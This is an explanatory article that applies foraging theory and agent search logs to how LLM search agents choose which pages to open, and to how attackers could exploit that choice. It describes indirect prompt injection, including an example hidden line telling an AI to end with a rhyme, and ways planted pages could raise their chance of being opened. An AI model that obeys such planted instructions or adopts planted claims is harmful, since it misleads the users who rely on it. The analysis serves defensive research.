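# How AI agents choose what to read, and how attackers can steer the choice

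## What does an agent decide when it searches and reads?

A search agent is a language model that issues queries, opens pages and decides when to answer. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all work roughly this way when they search the web, as do the "deep research" tools that run for many minutes on a single question. Ordinary software, usually called a harness, sits between the model and the web. It sends the model's requests to a search engine and adds the results to the model's context, which is the text the model draws on to write its next step. Most of these systems repeat a cycle known as ReAct, in which the model reasons over what it has so far, requests an action and receives the result.

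Anyone can publish on the web, so some search results will come from people who want the agent to reach a particular answer. Their influence depends partly on which pages the agent reads, and it chooses those pages based on very little information.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks which portable water filter to take on a week's hike. The agent first decides whether to search at all, since the model may already have an answer from its training. When it makes this decision, it sees only the conversation and its operator's instructions. Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825.

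If the agent searches, it has to choose the search terms. The first query comes mostly from the conversation, shortened to about a dozen terms. Amani and colleagues found, in logs donated by users of four chatbots, that later queries take more of their terms from earlier search results. So a result can influence what the agent searches for next, perhaps even if the agent never opens it.

The search engine returns a ranked list of, say, ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a short piece of text). Some tools add more. Anthropic's, for example, gives a date for each page. A cue is anything the agent can see before it opens a page, including the page's rank and any rating beside it. For the water filter, the agent might see two shops, five review sites, a manufacturer and two forum threads, but not whether any of the reviewers tested a filter. The agent uses the cues to estimate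 each page's value, an estimate that foraging theory calls information scent, and then chooses which pages to open.

An agent usually leaves most search results unopened. *Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. The agents that could open pages averaged 58 to 81 searches per question, depending on the model and its tools, and opened 5 to 13 pages.

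Opening a page means fetching its full text, but the model does not always receive all of it. In the most common design, which Liu and colleagues call visit-and-read, the harness adds an extract or summary of the page to the context when the agent opens it, before the agent knows which detail it will need later. The system in *LiteResearcher* (2026) works this way and fits the summary to the query. Other harnesses open the page in a session and let the agent search it for particular words. OpenAI's search tool logs searching, opening a page and finding something within a page as separate actions. Anthropic's fetch tool cuts a page off at a length the developer sets, and its newer version lets the model write code that filters the page first. Agents make the same decision in private document stores. In *GRASP* (2026), a search returns single sentences, and the agent chooses whether to read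 the paragraph around one of them.

An opened page also gives the agent new links, so whoever wrote the page chose some of the agent's options for what to read next. The agent can follow one of these links, return to the result list or search again, with everything it has read so far in its context. For security reasons, Anthropic's tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, never ones the model makes up.

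The agent stops searching and answers when it judges that it has enough information or when it runs out of budget. Budgets in experiments range from three tool calls in one test in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) to 300 turns in the BrowseComp runs.

Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGEO*, write the loop down formally. At each step *t* the agent picks one action:

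*a*(*t*) ∈ {search, open, answer}

(They say "crawl" for open.) It picks on the basis of its history, which contains the user's request, every query so far with its result list, and every page it has opened. The set of links it can open is

*L*(*t*) = {links in all result lists so far} ∪ {links on all pages opened so far}

Both sets grow as the agent works. The agent can therefore find a page because it ranks well for some query or because another page links to it, even if the search engine never returns it.

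### Systems that leave the model no choice

In retrieval-augmented generation, the older way of connecting a language model to documents, a retriever scores the stored passages against the user's question. The software then gives the model a fixed number of the highest-scoring passages, and the model answers without having chosen which ones to read.

Some systems called agents still work partly this way. The agent in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) has two actions, search and answer. It writes its own queries and decides when to stop, but the top-ranked documents enter its history automatically after each search. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes most earlier agentic search systems as reasoning directly over search results. It adds a separate tool for opening documents, which it compares to a person's click.

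When the software feeds the top search results straight to the model, ranking well is enough to get a page read. If the agent chooses which results to open, an attacker's page must also look worth opening. The attacker can influence that choice, because they write the page's title and usually have a lot of control over the snippet.

### What an attacker can plant

Injected content is material that an attacker has placed where an agent may read it. It can be a false claim or an instruction. In the running example, a page might make the false claim that a certain filter weighs 60 grams, when it weighs 300. The text is otherwise ordinary, and an agent that believes it will give the hiker bad advice.

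The other kind is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions to a model are hidden in material it reads while doing a user's task. As a harmless example, a filter review could include a line, in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI model reading it to end its answer with a rhyme. If a rhyme appears, the model has followed a stranger's instruction, since the hiker never asked for one. This can happen because the user's request and the page's text both reach the model as words in the same context, and the model has to determine which words carry authority.

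*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, among others, with introducing the idea, and notes that the attacker needs no access to the channel between user and agent. The attacker also doesn't have to pick a victim, because a single planted document can affect every user whose query retrieves it, according to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026).

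The two kinds can fail separately. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model may refuse a planted instruction and still build a planted falsehood into its answer. A defence that looks only for commands would miss the 60-gram filter.

Their paper also sets out a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do, which serves well as the basic case. The user is honest. The attacker publishes pages on the open web, aimed at a main query and the follow-ups an agent is likely to try. The attacker cannot change how the search engine ranks pages, does not control high-authority sites such as Wikipedia or government domains, and has no access to the agent's instructions, memory, reasoning or tools. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) divides control in much the same way, with the attacker controlling the page's title,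 body and metadata, and the service controlling everything from retrieval onward.

An attacker may have no website in a private document store, but can often submit a product review or a support ticket that ends up there.

### The chain of exposure

For a planted page to do harm by being read, three things have to happen in order. The page must surface, that is, appear among the results the agent is shown. The agent must open it. And the agent must adopt what it finds, so that its answer or action follows what the page says. The probabilities multiply:

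P(harm through reading) = P(surfaced) × P(opened given surfaced) × P(adopted given opened)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page appears in the search results for half of the relevant requests, the agent opens it one time in five when it appears, and the agent adopts its claim half the time after opening it. The agent then adopts the claim in five of every hundred relevant requests (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05).

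Most published figures cover only part of this product. The survey of agent threats reports attack success rates above 60 per cent from InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, two test suites for injected instructions. An attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal appears in the agent's answer or action. But Zhou and colleagues note that InjecAgent starts after the hostile text has reached the model. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's page always appears in the search results. Their search tool also returns the page text with the snippet whenever it has any, so the agent does not decide separately whether to open the page. Their highest overall rate, 31.4 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash, therefore measures almost only the third term. It would overstate the danger from any one page on the real web, where the page still has to appear in the results and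 the agent has to choose to open it.

Getting instructions into a model's context also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Zhou and colleagues built pages that contained instructions and were designed to rank well. Without a defence, 94 per cent of these pages reached the top ten under BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, and in this pipeline the top ten go straight into the model's context. In a follow-up with 104 such cases and two small models, they could not confirm any case in which the model carried out the planted task, though four cases in each test condition remained unresolved.

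The formula covers one page and one request, but attackers can publish many pages and agents can search many times. These chances are not independent, because a second page making the same claim may be more persuasive once the agent has read the first. Adoption also has to be compared with a baseline, because an agent might have recommended the attacker's filter anyway. To account for this, Chen and colleagues run every task again with clean results, and Ye and colleagues use fictional products, which an agent could hardly recommend unless it had read the planted material.

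### Influence without opening

A snippet is text too, and the agent has read it by the time it decides what to open. So a planted claim can reach the answer by a second route that skips the page altogether. Write *s* for the chance that the page surfaces, *o* for the chance that the agent opens it once surfaced, *a* for the chance of adoption after opening, and *b* for the chance of adoption from the cues alone. Then

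P(harm) = *s* × [*o* × *a* + (1 − *o*) × *b*]

The first part is the chain of exposure and the second part is the snippet route.

*b* is probably well above zero. When Liu and colleagues stopped their agents from opening pages, the agents still answered between 27.5 and 62 per cent of the BrowseComp questions, depending on the model. Some of those answers may have come from the models' memory, but agents clearly use snippets as evidence. The snippets in Xiao and Yu's design were nine words long and still often revealed which answer a document supported, so an agent could go wrong without opening anything.

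The product tests by Ye and colleagues give more direct evidence that an agent can recommend a product without opening a page about it. In one condition, an agent using the model Qwen-3.6 recommended the fictional product 25 times across 64 shopping questions. It had opened a page about the product in at most 16 cases, so at least nine recommendations rested on search results alone.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, snippets had little effect. When the attacker's claim was in the snippet and the page text was neutral, the attack succeeded in only 1.2 per cent of cases on average across 13 models. But the agent could usually see the page text next to the snippet. The two findings are consistent if snippets influence an agent mainly when it has no fuller text to compare them with, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

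Users can't easily tell which route an answer took. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites. In Amani and colleagues' data, 14 to 53 per cent of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched search results that the answer didn't cite.

### Why the middle term matters

The first term, surfacing, is largely the old contest between publishers and search engines. The third has been studied in many experiments, and in much of this work researchers give the model the page and observe what it does. Opening has been studied less, partly because it was not a separate event until models began to choose what to read.

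The chance that an agent opens a page in its search results also varies widely. Ye and colleagues inserted their page at fifth place in a list of ten results and let the agent choose. Agents opened a plain product page in the first round of searching in 11 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Assuming that agents read every page in their results would therefore overstate the number of reads by a factor of two to nine.

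The agent alone determines *o*, using a few words that the page's author may have written to influence it. If such cues can raise *o*, an attacker can get the agent to read a page without improving the page's rank or its argument. A defender can also reduce harm by lowering *o*, since halving it halves the harm done through reading, whatever the page contains and whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack.

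However, opening fewer pages can sometimes increase harm. In the formula with both routes, each unit increase in *o* changes the total harm by *s* × (*a* − *b*). Each extra opening adds risk when the page is more persuasive than its snippet. But if the snippet makes a claim that the page does not support, *b* can exceed *a*, and the agent does better to open the page and check.

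## What would an efficient searcher read, and when would it move on?

To judge whether an agent reads too much or too little, we need a standard. Ecologists built one for animals looking for food. A bird eating insects from a bush finds fewer of them over time, and at some point it does better to fly to another bush. On the way, it meets insects that may be too small to be worth eating. Foraging theory models these choices as maximizing food per unit of time. In 1976, Eric Charnov worked out when the bird should leave the bush, and Stephens and Krebs later wrote the standard book on the subject, *Foraging theory* (1986).

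Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied the same mathematics to people looking for information, replacing energy with the value of what they find. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, set out three kinds of model. Scent models describe how a searcher uses cues to judge a page it hasn't seen, patch models describe how long it stays in one place, and diet models describe which items it should take.

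Pirolli and Card expect real people to satisfice, which means taking an option that is good enough rather than working out the best one. They use the optimum to describe what a given environment makes possible. The optimum is also a useful baseline for studying attacks, because one can change a number that an attacker controls and see how an efficient searcher should respond.

### From cues to a choice

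A searcher looking at a link sees a few words and has to guess what lies behind them. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built a computer model of a person doing this. It runs inside ACT-R, a general simulation of human memory and attention, and it scores each link on a page by how strongly the link's words are associated with the words of the searcher's goal:

scent(*L*) = Σ *W*(*j*) × *S*(*j*, *i*), summed over every word *j* in the link and every word *i* in the goal

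*S*(*j*, *i*) is the strength of association between the two words, roughly the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than by chance. Fu and Pirolli estimated it by counting words in large collections of text, so they did not have to fit it to the people they were studying. *W*(*j*) is the attention a word receives. It shrinks as a link gets longer, and beyond about twenty words the total attention hardly grows.

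In the hiker's water filter example, the goal might contain the words "filter" and "weight". If "grams" occurs near "weight" twenty times as often as chance would predict, its pairing with "weight" contributes ln 20, or about 3.0, before the attention weight is applied. If it occurs near "filter" no more often than chance, that pairing contributes nothing. A link to a table of postal charges could get the same 3.0.

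The model then chooses among links with a probability that depends on all of their scents:

P(*n*) = exp(scent(*n*)/τ) / Σ exp(scent(*k*)/τ), summed over every link *k* on offer

τ (tau) sets how noisy the choice is. As it shrinks, the link with the most scent wins more often. With τ at 1, three links with scents of 3, 2 and 1 have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If someone rewrites the third link so that its scent rises to 3, its probability goes up to 42 per cent, and the best honest link falls from 67 to 42. The page behind the third link is the same as before.

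The scent formula doesn't depend on that page. Its associations come from ordinary writing, where words are usually a fair guide to what follows, and it assumes the same is true here. An attacker benefits from a gap between what a forager expects to gain and what it actually gains. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, separate the two and note that a forager is efficient only when they match.

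The first version of SNIF-ACT scored every link on a page before choosing. People seldom do that, so the second version goes down the page one link at a time. After each link, it can read the next one, click the best so far or go back to the previous page. The value of reading another link falls as it reads more of them. Going back becomes worthwhile when the average scent on the current page falls below the average on earlier pages by more than a fixed penalty for returning. In Fu and Pirolli's illustration, scent falls from 10 at the first link to 2 at the fifth and stays there. After four links, the model is more likely to click the best one than to read another, and after eight it is most likely to go back.

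Fu and Pirolli first compared the model with four people who thought aloud while each doing two tasks, one of which was to find a set of film posters for sale. Of the 91 links these people followed, the model ranked 19 first and 15 second. Only two were the topmost link on the page. A larger test used 74 people on two sites, Yahoo's help pages and a company's internal site. The second version of the model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each link on the Yahoo site, and 69 per cent on the company site. A rival model based on a link's position accounted for 45 and 3 per cent.

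Those are good fits, though the study's conditions made them easier to get. Whenever the model chose a different link from the person's, the researchers put it back on the person's path. They also dropped the least visited pages and asked people not to use the sites' search boxes. Nobody had written the links to mislead.

Settling for a good-enough link can mean missing the right one. On four of the sixteen tasks, no participant found the target page. When the first version of SNIF-ACT browsed freely, it found the page in 7 to 24 per cent of its runs on those tasks, probably because the right links were far down the page and the model read every link. A search agent receives the whole result list at once, so it could in principle do the same.

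### When to leave a patch

A patch is a cluster of information, such as a site or a result list, that yields less the longer it is read. Let *g*(*t*) be the total value a searcher has gained after time *t* in a patch, and let *T* be the travel time needed to reach the next one. If all patches are alike, the searcher's overall rate of gain is

*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

The best moment to leave is where this rate peaks, so its slope there is zero. Differentiating gives

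[*g*′(*t*) × (*t* + *T*) − *g*(*t*)] / (*t* + *T*)² = 0

and the top of the fraction has to vanish, so at the best leaving time *t*\*

*g*′(*t*\*) = *g*(*t*\*) / (*t*\* + *T*)

This is Charnov's marginal value theorem. The left side is the searcher's current rate of gain, and the right side is its average rate over the whole trip, including travel time. The searcher should stay until its current rate falls below that average.

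Suppose a review site holds ten useful facts about water filters, and a searcher's gain follows *g*(*t*) = 10(1 − e^(−0.5*t*)), with time in minutes. It has about 3.9 facts after one minute, 6.3 after two and 8.6 after four. The rate at which it finds them is *g*′(*t*) = 5e^(−0.5*t*), and putting both into the theorem leaves

e^(0.5*t*\*) = 1 + (*t*\* + *T*)/2

This has no tidy solution, but it is easy to solve by trial.

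| Travel time (minutes) | Best time to stay | Facts collected | Facts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 1.11 |

An efficient searcher therefore leaves about a third of a site unread when the next one is two minutes away. When sites are harder to reach, it reads more of each one but still does worse overall. For a search agent, travel means writing a new query, waiting for the results and reading the snippets. Slow or expensive searches should make it stay longer on each site, which benefits the owner of a site with many planted pages.

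When patches differ, the searcher should leave each one when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment. Suppose that, in the world where the average is 1.59 facts per minute, it finds a rare site with only five facts, which it collects along the curve 5(1 − e^(−0.5*t*)). Its rate of gain there falls to 1.59 after 0.9 minutes, so it should leave then, with fewer than two facts. Staying longer to make up for the travel time would be a mistake, because that time is already spent.

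The shape of the gain curve depends on how the material is arranged. Pirolli and Card analysed Scatter/Gather, an experimental browser that grouped documents into clusters and listed the titles in each. With the titles in no particular order, relevant ones turned up at a steady pace, so the searcher had no reason to leave a cluster before its end. Sorting the titles by relevance would put most of the value near the top, so the searcher would leave earlier and gain faster. A better sort would strengthen both effects. Good ranking makes it sensible to read only the top of a list, which makes the top places more valuable to anyone who wants to plant something there.

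A searcher cannot see the slope of its own gain curve, so it needs a practical sign that it is time to leave. In *Foraging Theory*, a later review of the field, Stephens (1990) stresses that the theorem describes the best outcome, not a rule for when to leave. The rule that comes closest depends on how the food is spread. If every patch holds the same number of items, a forager can leave after finding that many. If the number varies a lot, it does better to leave after a stretch of unsuccessful searching, which is also evidence that the patch was poor from the start.

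In an experiment Stephens describes, Kamil, Yoerg and Clements gave blue jays a choice between a poor but steady source of food and a rich one that suddenly ran out after three, six or nine items. The number stayed the same for each bird within a treatment, so counting would have been the best policy. The jays combined counting with a rule of leaving after a run of bad luck. The experimenters argued that this mixture is safer, since a bird that only counted would miss the extra food if the rich source improved.

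If a searcher leaves a site only after a run of bad luck, whoever writes the site can exploit that rule. They could space minor but relevant details through a long site so that the searcher never goes long enough without finding something relevant to leave.

### Which items to read at all

The diet model covers a searcher that meets items one after another and can take or ignore each. Suppose it meets items of a certain type λ (lambda) times per minute of searching. Each is worth *g* and takes *h* minutes to handle, which for a page means opening and reading it. In one minute of searching, the items it takes bring in Σλ*g* and cost a further Σλ*h* minutes, so its rate is

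*R* = Σλ*g* / (1 + Σλ*h*)

with both sums running over the types it takes. Let *A* be the top of this fraction and *B* the bottom, for the better types alone. Adding a poorer type with values λ₂, *g*₂ and *h*₂ raises the rate only if

(*A* + λ₂*g*₂) / (*B* + λ₂*h*₂) > *A*/*B*

Multiplying out and cancelling λ₂ leaves *g*₂/*h*₂ > *A*/*B*. A poorer item is worth taking only if its value per minute of handling exceeds the rate the searcher would get by skipping it and looking for a better one.

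Suppose good pages turn up 0.2 times per minute of searching, are worth 10 and take 2 minutes to read. A searcher that reads only these gains 0.2 × 10 / (1 + 0.2 × 2), or 1.43 per minute. Plain pages are worth 2 and also take 2 minutes, so reading them gains only 1 per minute, and the searcher should skip them. If plain pages turned up 0.5 times per minute of searching and it read them all as well, its overall gain would fall to 1.25 per minute.

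Because λ₂ cancels, the decision to read plain pages doesn't depend on how common they are. Pirolli and Card use junk mail as an example. If it isn't worth reading, getting more of it doesn't change that. In the model, an efficient forager also either always takes a given type or always leaves it.

Crows on a beach follow something close to this rule. They dig up clams and then leave many of the small ones unopened. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, Richardson and Verbeek explained this by the time it takes to open a clam. They compared the value per minute of opening a small clam with what a crow could expect from searching for a large one and opening that instead. Their model closely predicted what share of clams of each size the crows would eat. An agent that has run a search is in a similar position, because the effort it has already spent on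 the search is no reason to open a weak result.

Stephens distinguishes choosing among the items a searcher encounters from changing what it encounters, as an animal does by moving to another part of its habitat. Agents change what they encounter whenever they rewrite a query, and a better query raises the encounter rate λ for good pages.

### When the good-looking items may be forgeries

The junk-mail result depends on recognising junk mail at sight. In nature, some prey resemble others that are worth much more or much less. A forager that cannot tell two species apart has to treat them as one type with an average value, as Stephens explains, citing Thomas Getty's work on mimics. The abundance of worthless lookalikes then does matter, because each additional one lowers the average.

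Suppose that a share *f* of the good-looking pages are forgeries, worth nothing but just as slow to read. Good-looking pages still turn up 0.2 times per minute, so each forgery takes the place of a genuine page, as it would in a result list of fixed length. Reading only good-looking pages now earns

*R* = 0.2 × 10 × (1 − *f*) / 1.4 = 1.43 × (1 − *f*)

Plain pages return 1 per minute of reading, and a searcher that skips them gets less than that once *f* exceeds 0.3. If it knows *f*, it should ignore plain pages up to that point, even though as many as three in ten of the pages it opens are worthless. Above 0.3, it should read both kinds.

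The 30 per cent threshold doesn't depend on how many plain pages there are, but the rates in the following table do. The table again uses 0.5 plain pages per minute.

| Share of good-looking pages that are forged | Rate, good-looking only | Rate, both kinds | Rate, plain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.43 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

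A searcher that knows what share of good-looking pages are forged should give up on them altogether only when that share is more than 90 per cent. The threshold is this high because a genuine page is worth five plain ones, while a forgery wastes only two minutes. Even a cue that is usually wrong can still be worth following if the searcher risks only time.

The result depends on when, if ever, the searcher can recognise a forgery. If it could spot each one from the result list, it would waste no time on them, and plain pages would become worth reading only when more than 37.5 per cent were forged. If it recognises a forgery only after reading it, it can still estimate *f* and start reading plain pages too at the right point. But a searcher that cannot recognise a forgery even after reading it never switches. It counts every forged page as worth 10, so it always puts its rate at 1.43 per minute.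 When 60 per cent are forged, the true rate is 0.57, about a quarter less than it would get by reading both kinds. The plain pages it skips may be the ones that would have exposed the forgeries. If the hiker's agent accepts a page that lists the 300-gram filter at 60 grams, it has no reason to open a plain forum thread in which someone weighed the filter.

False pages that seem valuable also make a searcher leave honest sites too early, because they raise its estimate of what it could get elsewhere. With the patch curve from earlier, 10(1 − e^(−0.5*t*)), a searcher that thinks its environment yields 1.43 per minute will leave an honest site after 2.5 minutes. If the best rate it could really get is 0.75 per minute, it should stay for 3.8 minutes.

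### How closely animals and people follow the theory

An early review, *Optimal foraging*, concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well. That conclusion was optimistic about the models' numerical predictions. Stephens and Krebs later tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, although Stephens adds that about 64 per cent of the studies were not designed to test exact predictions.

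Predictions of general direction did much better. Animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away, and Stephens knew of only two studies that disagreed in any respect. Over 75 per cent of the relevant studies found that animals also prefer items with more value per minute of handling. The all-or-nothing rule failed consistently, since real animals sometimes take a given type of prey and sometimes leave it. Stephens points out that the mathematics no longer predicts this rule once an animal's choices can vary at all, whereas nearly any model that maximises a rate predicts the effect of travel time. Likewise, for the thresholds in the forged-page example, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the 30 per cent figure.

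People also usually stay in a patch too long, even when they adjust in the right direction. *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Constantino and Daw in which people adjusted to how rich their environment was, as the theorem predicts, but harvested each patch for longer than would have maximized their reward. Proposed explanations include people's perception of time, the greater loss of reward from leaving too early than too late, and the possibility that overstaying is a by-product of learning about the environment as well as possible.

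Leaving too early can be worse than staying too long. At the filter site, with two minutes of travel, the best stay is 2.3 minutes. Leaving a minute earlier lowers the overall rate by 9 per cent, while staying a minute longer lowers it by 4 per cent. Someone unsure when to leave does well to err on the long side, so some of what looks like a bias toward staying too long may be sensible caution. Language-model agents also tend to persist with dead ends, but the causes may be different.

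Hong and Wolfe (2024), in *Research on re-searching*, tested whether interruptions change when people leave a patch. They had 21 people pick "berries" by clicking red squares in a grid of 400, with two seconds of travel between patches. Ripe berries were a brighter red than unripe ones, but the shades overlapped, so nobody could pick perfectly. In some patches, a question interrupted the picking after 8 to 12 seconds. If people strictly followed the theorem, they would count the lost time, accept a lower average and pick for longer. But they collected good berries at about the same rate with and without the interruption, and about the same share of their clicks landed on good ones. The interruptions lasted only about two seconds on average, so this is weak evidence about longer ones.

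A forager's own state also matters. Van Dooren, de Kleijn and colleagues (2021), in *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task*, put 119 people in an excited or a sad mood and gave them five minutes to find berries hidden in bushes. How aroused people felt predicted how much they explored, and how pleasant they felt predicted how much they exploited what they had found. The basic theorem accounts for neither feeling because it derives the leaving time from the environment alone.

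### Where agents break the assumptions

In the basic models, a forager already knows the average yield of its environment. Hong and Wolfe list this among the theorem's known weaknesses, because real foragers have to learn the average and revise it when conditions change. An agent often starts a task with no record of earlier ones and opens only a few pages. If 30 per cent of good-looking pages are forged and an agent opens ten of them at random, it has a 15 per cent chance of opening at most one forgery, so it could underestimate how common forgeries are even if it recognises every one it reads. The sample is hardly random when an attacker has influenced which pages the agent finds.

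The agent also knows little about what it has passed over. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour point out that web searchers can see the other results and have some idea of what they give up by reading one of them, while chatbot users see a single answer and have no sense of opportunity cost. An agent is somewhere in between, because it sees the alternatives returned for its own query but not the pages that a different query would have found.

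Charnov's forager also goes on foraging indefinitely, whereas an agent usually has one question and a fixed budget. Simonelli and colleagues met this problem in a video game in which an astronaut had 25 or 50 seconds to collect coins from four areas. They could not use the theorem directly, since the best strategy under a deadline is to maximise the total collected by the end, so they computed the optimum from a tree of all possible sequences of moves. Questions with a single answer are also difficult, because an agent looking for one obscure fact may gain nothing for forty searches and then everything at once. Hong and Wolfe note that simple versions of the theorem become awkward when the rate of return is zero for long periods, and that one remedy is to use the searcher's expected rate instead of the observed one.

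A deadline also changes how much risk is worth taking. A forager that maximises its long-run average is indifferent between a safe option and a gamble with the same mean. According to Stephens, Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos (small North American birds) preferred the steady option when they were getting enough food and the variable one when they were not. An agent with two tool calls left and no answer is in a similar position to the hungry juncos. It may be right to open a long shot that it should have ignored earlier, and that long shot could be an attacker's page whose title promises something improbably precise.

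In the basic models, the only drawback of reading is the time it takes. An agent also uses compute to process text, and what it has read stays in its context and can influence later decisions, so a worthless page remains a burden after the agent has left it. Developers can include these drawbacks in the objective, and InForage, a training method that borrows from foraging theory, does something similar.

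Under attack, the most important assumption is that items are harmless. In the forged-page calculation, a page could at worst waste two minutes. Stephens lists toxins and predators among the things that traditional models leave out, and people do forage differently under threat. Hong and Wolfe describe a game by Thornton and colleagues in which players acted as sheep and had to watch for wolves while they fed. Having to watch for wolves made them switch more often between kinds of food.

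Harm is easy to add to the calculation. Let a forged page do expected damage *D*, which is the chance that the agent adopts its claim multiplied by the cost of acting on it, in the same units as a page's value. A good-looking page is then worth 10(1 − *f*) − *D* × *f* on average. With the other numbers as before, plain pages become worth reading when

*f* > 3 / (10 + *D*)

and good-looking pages stop being worth opening at all when

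*f* > 9 / (10 + *D*)

If forgeries do no harm, an efficient agent should start reading plain pages when 30 per cent of the good-looking ones are forged, and stop opening good-looking ones at 90 per cent, as found earlier. If a forgery does as much harm as a genuine page does good, these thresholds fall to 15 and 45 per cent. If it does nine times that much harm, which is easy to imagine for a payment or a drug dose, they fall to 3 and 9 per cent.

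## How do language-model agents search in practice, and can they be trained to search better?

Foraging theory describes how an efficient searcher would behave, while two large sets of logs show how search agents behave in practice. Amani and colleagues analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search engine between June and December 2025.

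### When agents search

People ask different chatbots different things, so a gap between two chatbots in the donated conversations may come from what their users asked. The test avoids this problem by giving each chatbot the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

Some of this spread could come from the operator's instructions about when to search, so the researchers swapped those instructions among three OpenAI models. The model o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and on 169 with those written for o4-mini. An operator can change how often an agent searches by changing its instructions, but in this comparison the choice of model made more difference.

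More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and compared its answers with and without web access, using another model to grade them out of five. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's score for factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29, although Claude's answers became more complete. Claude's small loss may mean little, because in a check of 30 answers the grader's accuracy score came within one point of the human graders' median only 67 per cent of the time. Still, there is no sign that Claude's many searches produced a large gain.

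### How many queries, and how few results

In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once. Claude sent one, received the results and then wrote the next. When the researchers called the models directly, Grok and DeepSeek also sent one query at a time, so the harness probably determines much of this pattern.

Whether an agent sends its queries together or one at a time affects how an attacker can steer it. Queries sent together can't be influenced by each other's results. An agent that searches one query at a time can correct a bad query sooner, but a misleading result can also affect every later query.

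| Chatbot | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 |

These averages from Amani and colleagues cover only prompts that led to a search. They mean an agent typically chooses from a few dozen results at most. If the list has only five or six results, a single planted page is a large part of what the agent can see.

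The results also come disproportionately from a few sites. Ten domains supplied 21 per cent of ChatGPT's results and 32 per cent of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were at the top for both, but neither was among Claude's ten most frequent domains. Anyone can post on Reddit or YouTube, so an attacker may find it easier to get into the results by posting there than by setting up a new website. However, an agent that uses a different search engine might almost never see the same post.

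### How one page can shape the next query

DeepResearchGym, the search engine that Ning and colleagues studied, searches fixed copies of the web, so the researchers could rerun old queries and recover the text each had returned. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, each meant to cover one task. Almost half the sessions had only one query. Of the rest, 90 per cent had ten or fewer, and 89 per cent of the gaps between queries lasted less than a minute.

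Nearly all agents asked for one, five or ten documents per query, and the number changed during only 1.35 per cent of sessions. An efficient forager would respond to poor results, perhaps by looking further down the list, but most of these agents seem to have had the number fixed in their software.

They changed the query instead. A model sorted a sample of these changes into four types:

| Change from one query to the next | Share of changes | Average overlap in results |
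|---|---|---|
| Moving to another aspect of the topic | 37% | 7% |
| Repeating nearly the same query | 32% | 78% |
| Narrowing | 22% | 23% |
| Broadening | 9% | 23% |

A near-repeat usually takes the agent back to the patch it has just left. In sessions looking for a simple fact, near-repeats grew to 43 per cent of query changes by the ninth step. Some of these may be useful checks, but the logs don't record whether the agent eventually got the right answer. A planted page that appears in the results for one query will probably appear again for a near-repeat, which gives the agent another chance to open it.

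Ning and colleagues also measured how many of the new words in a query had already appeared in retrieved text:

share traceable = (new words found in earlier results) / (all new words)

Suppose the hiker's agent searches for "light water filter" and then for "light water filter hollow fibre freezing". The second query adds three words. If the earlier results contained "hollow" and "fibre" but not "freezing", the share is two thirds.

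The average was 54 per cent with all earlier results in the session counted, and 49 per cent with only the most recent results counted. It was 78 per cent when agents narrowed a query and 21 per cent when they nearly repeated one.

The agents may not have taken those words from the results, because a page about water filters will often contain the next word an agent would have used anyway. Amani and colleagues traced new query words to their likely sources and found large differences between chatbots. On ChatGPT and Claude, most new words came from the conversation, even in later queries, and search results contributed little. On Grok, search results contributed substantially. The 54 per cent is therefore better treated as an upper limit on word-for-word borrowing than as an estimate of influence.

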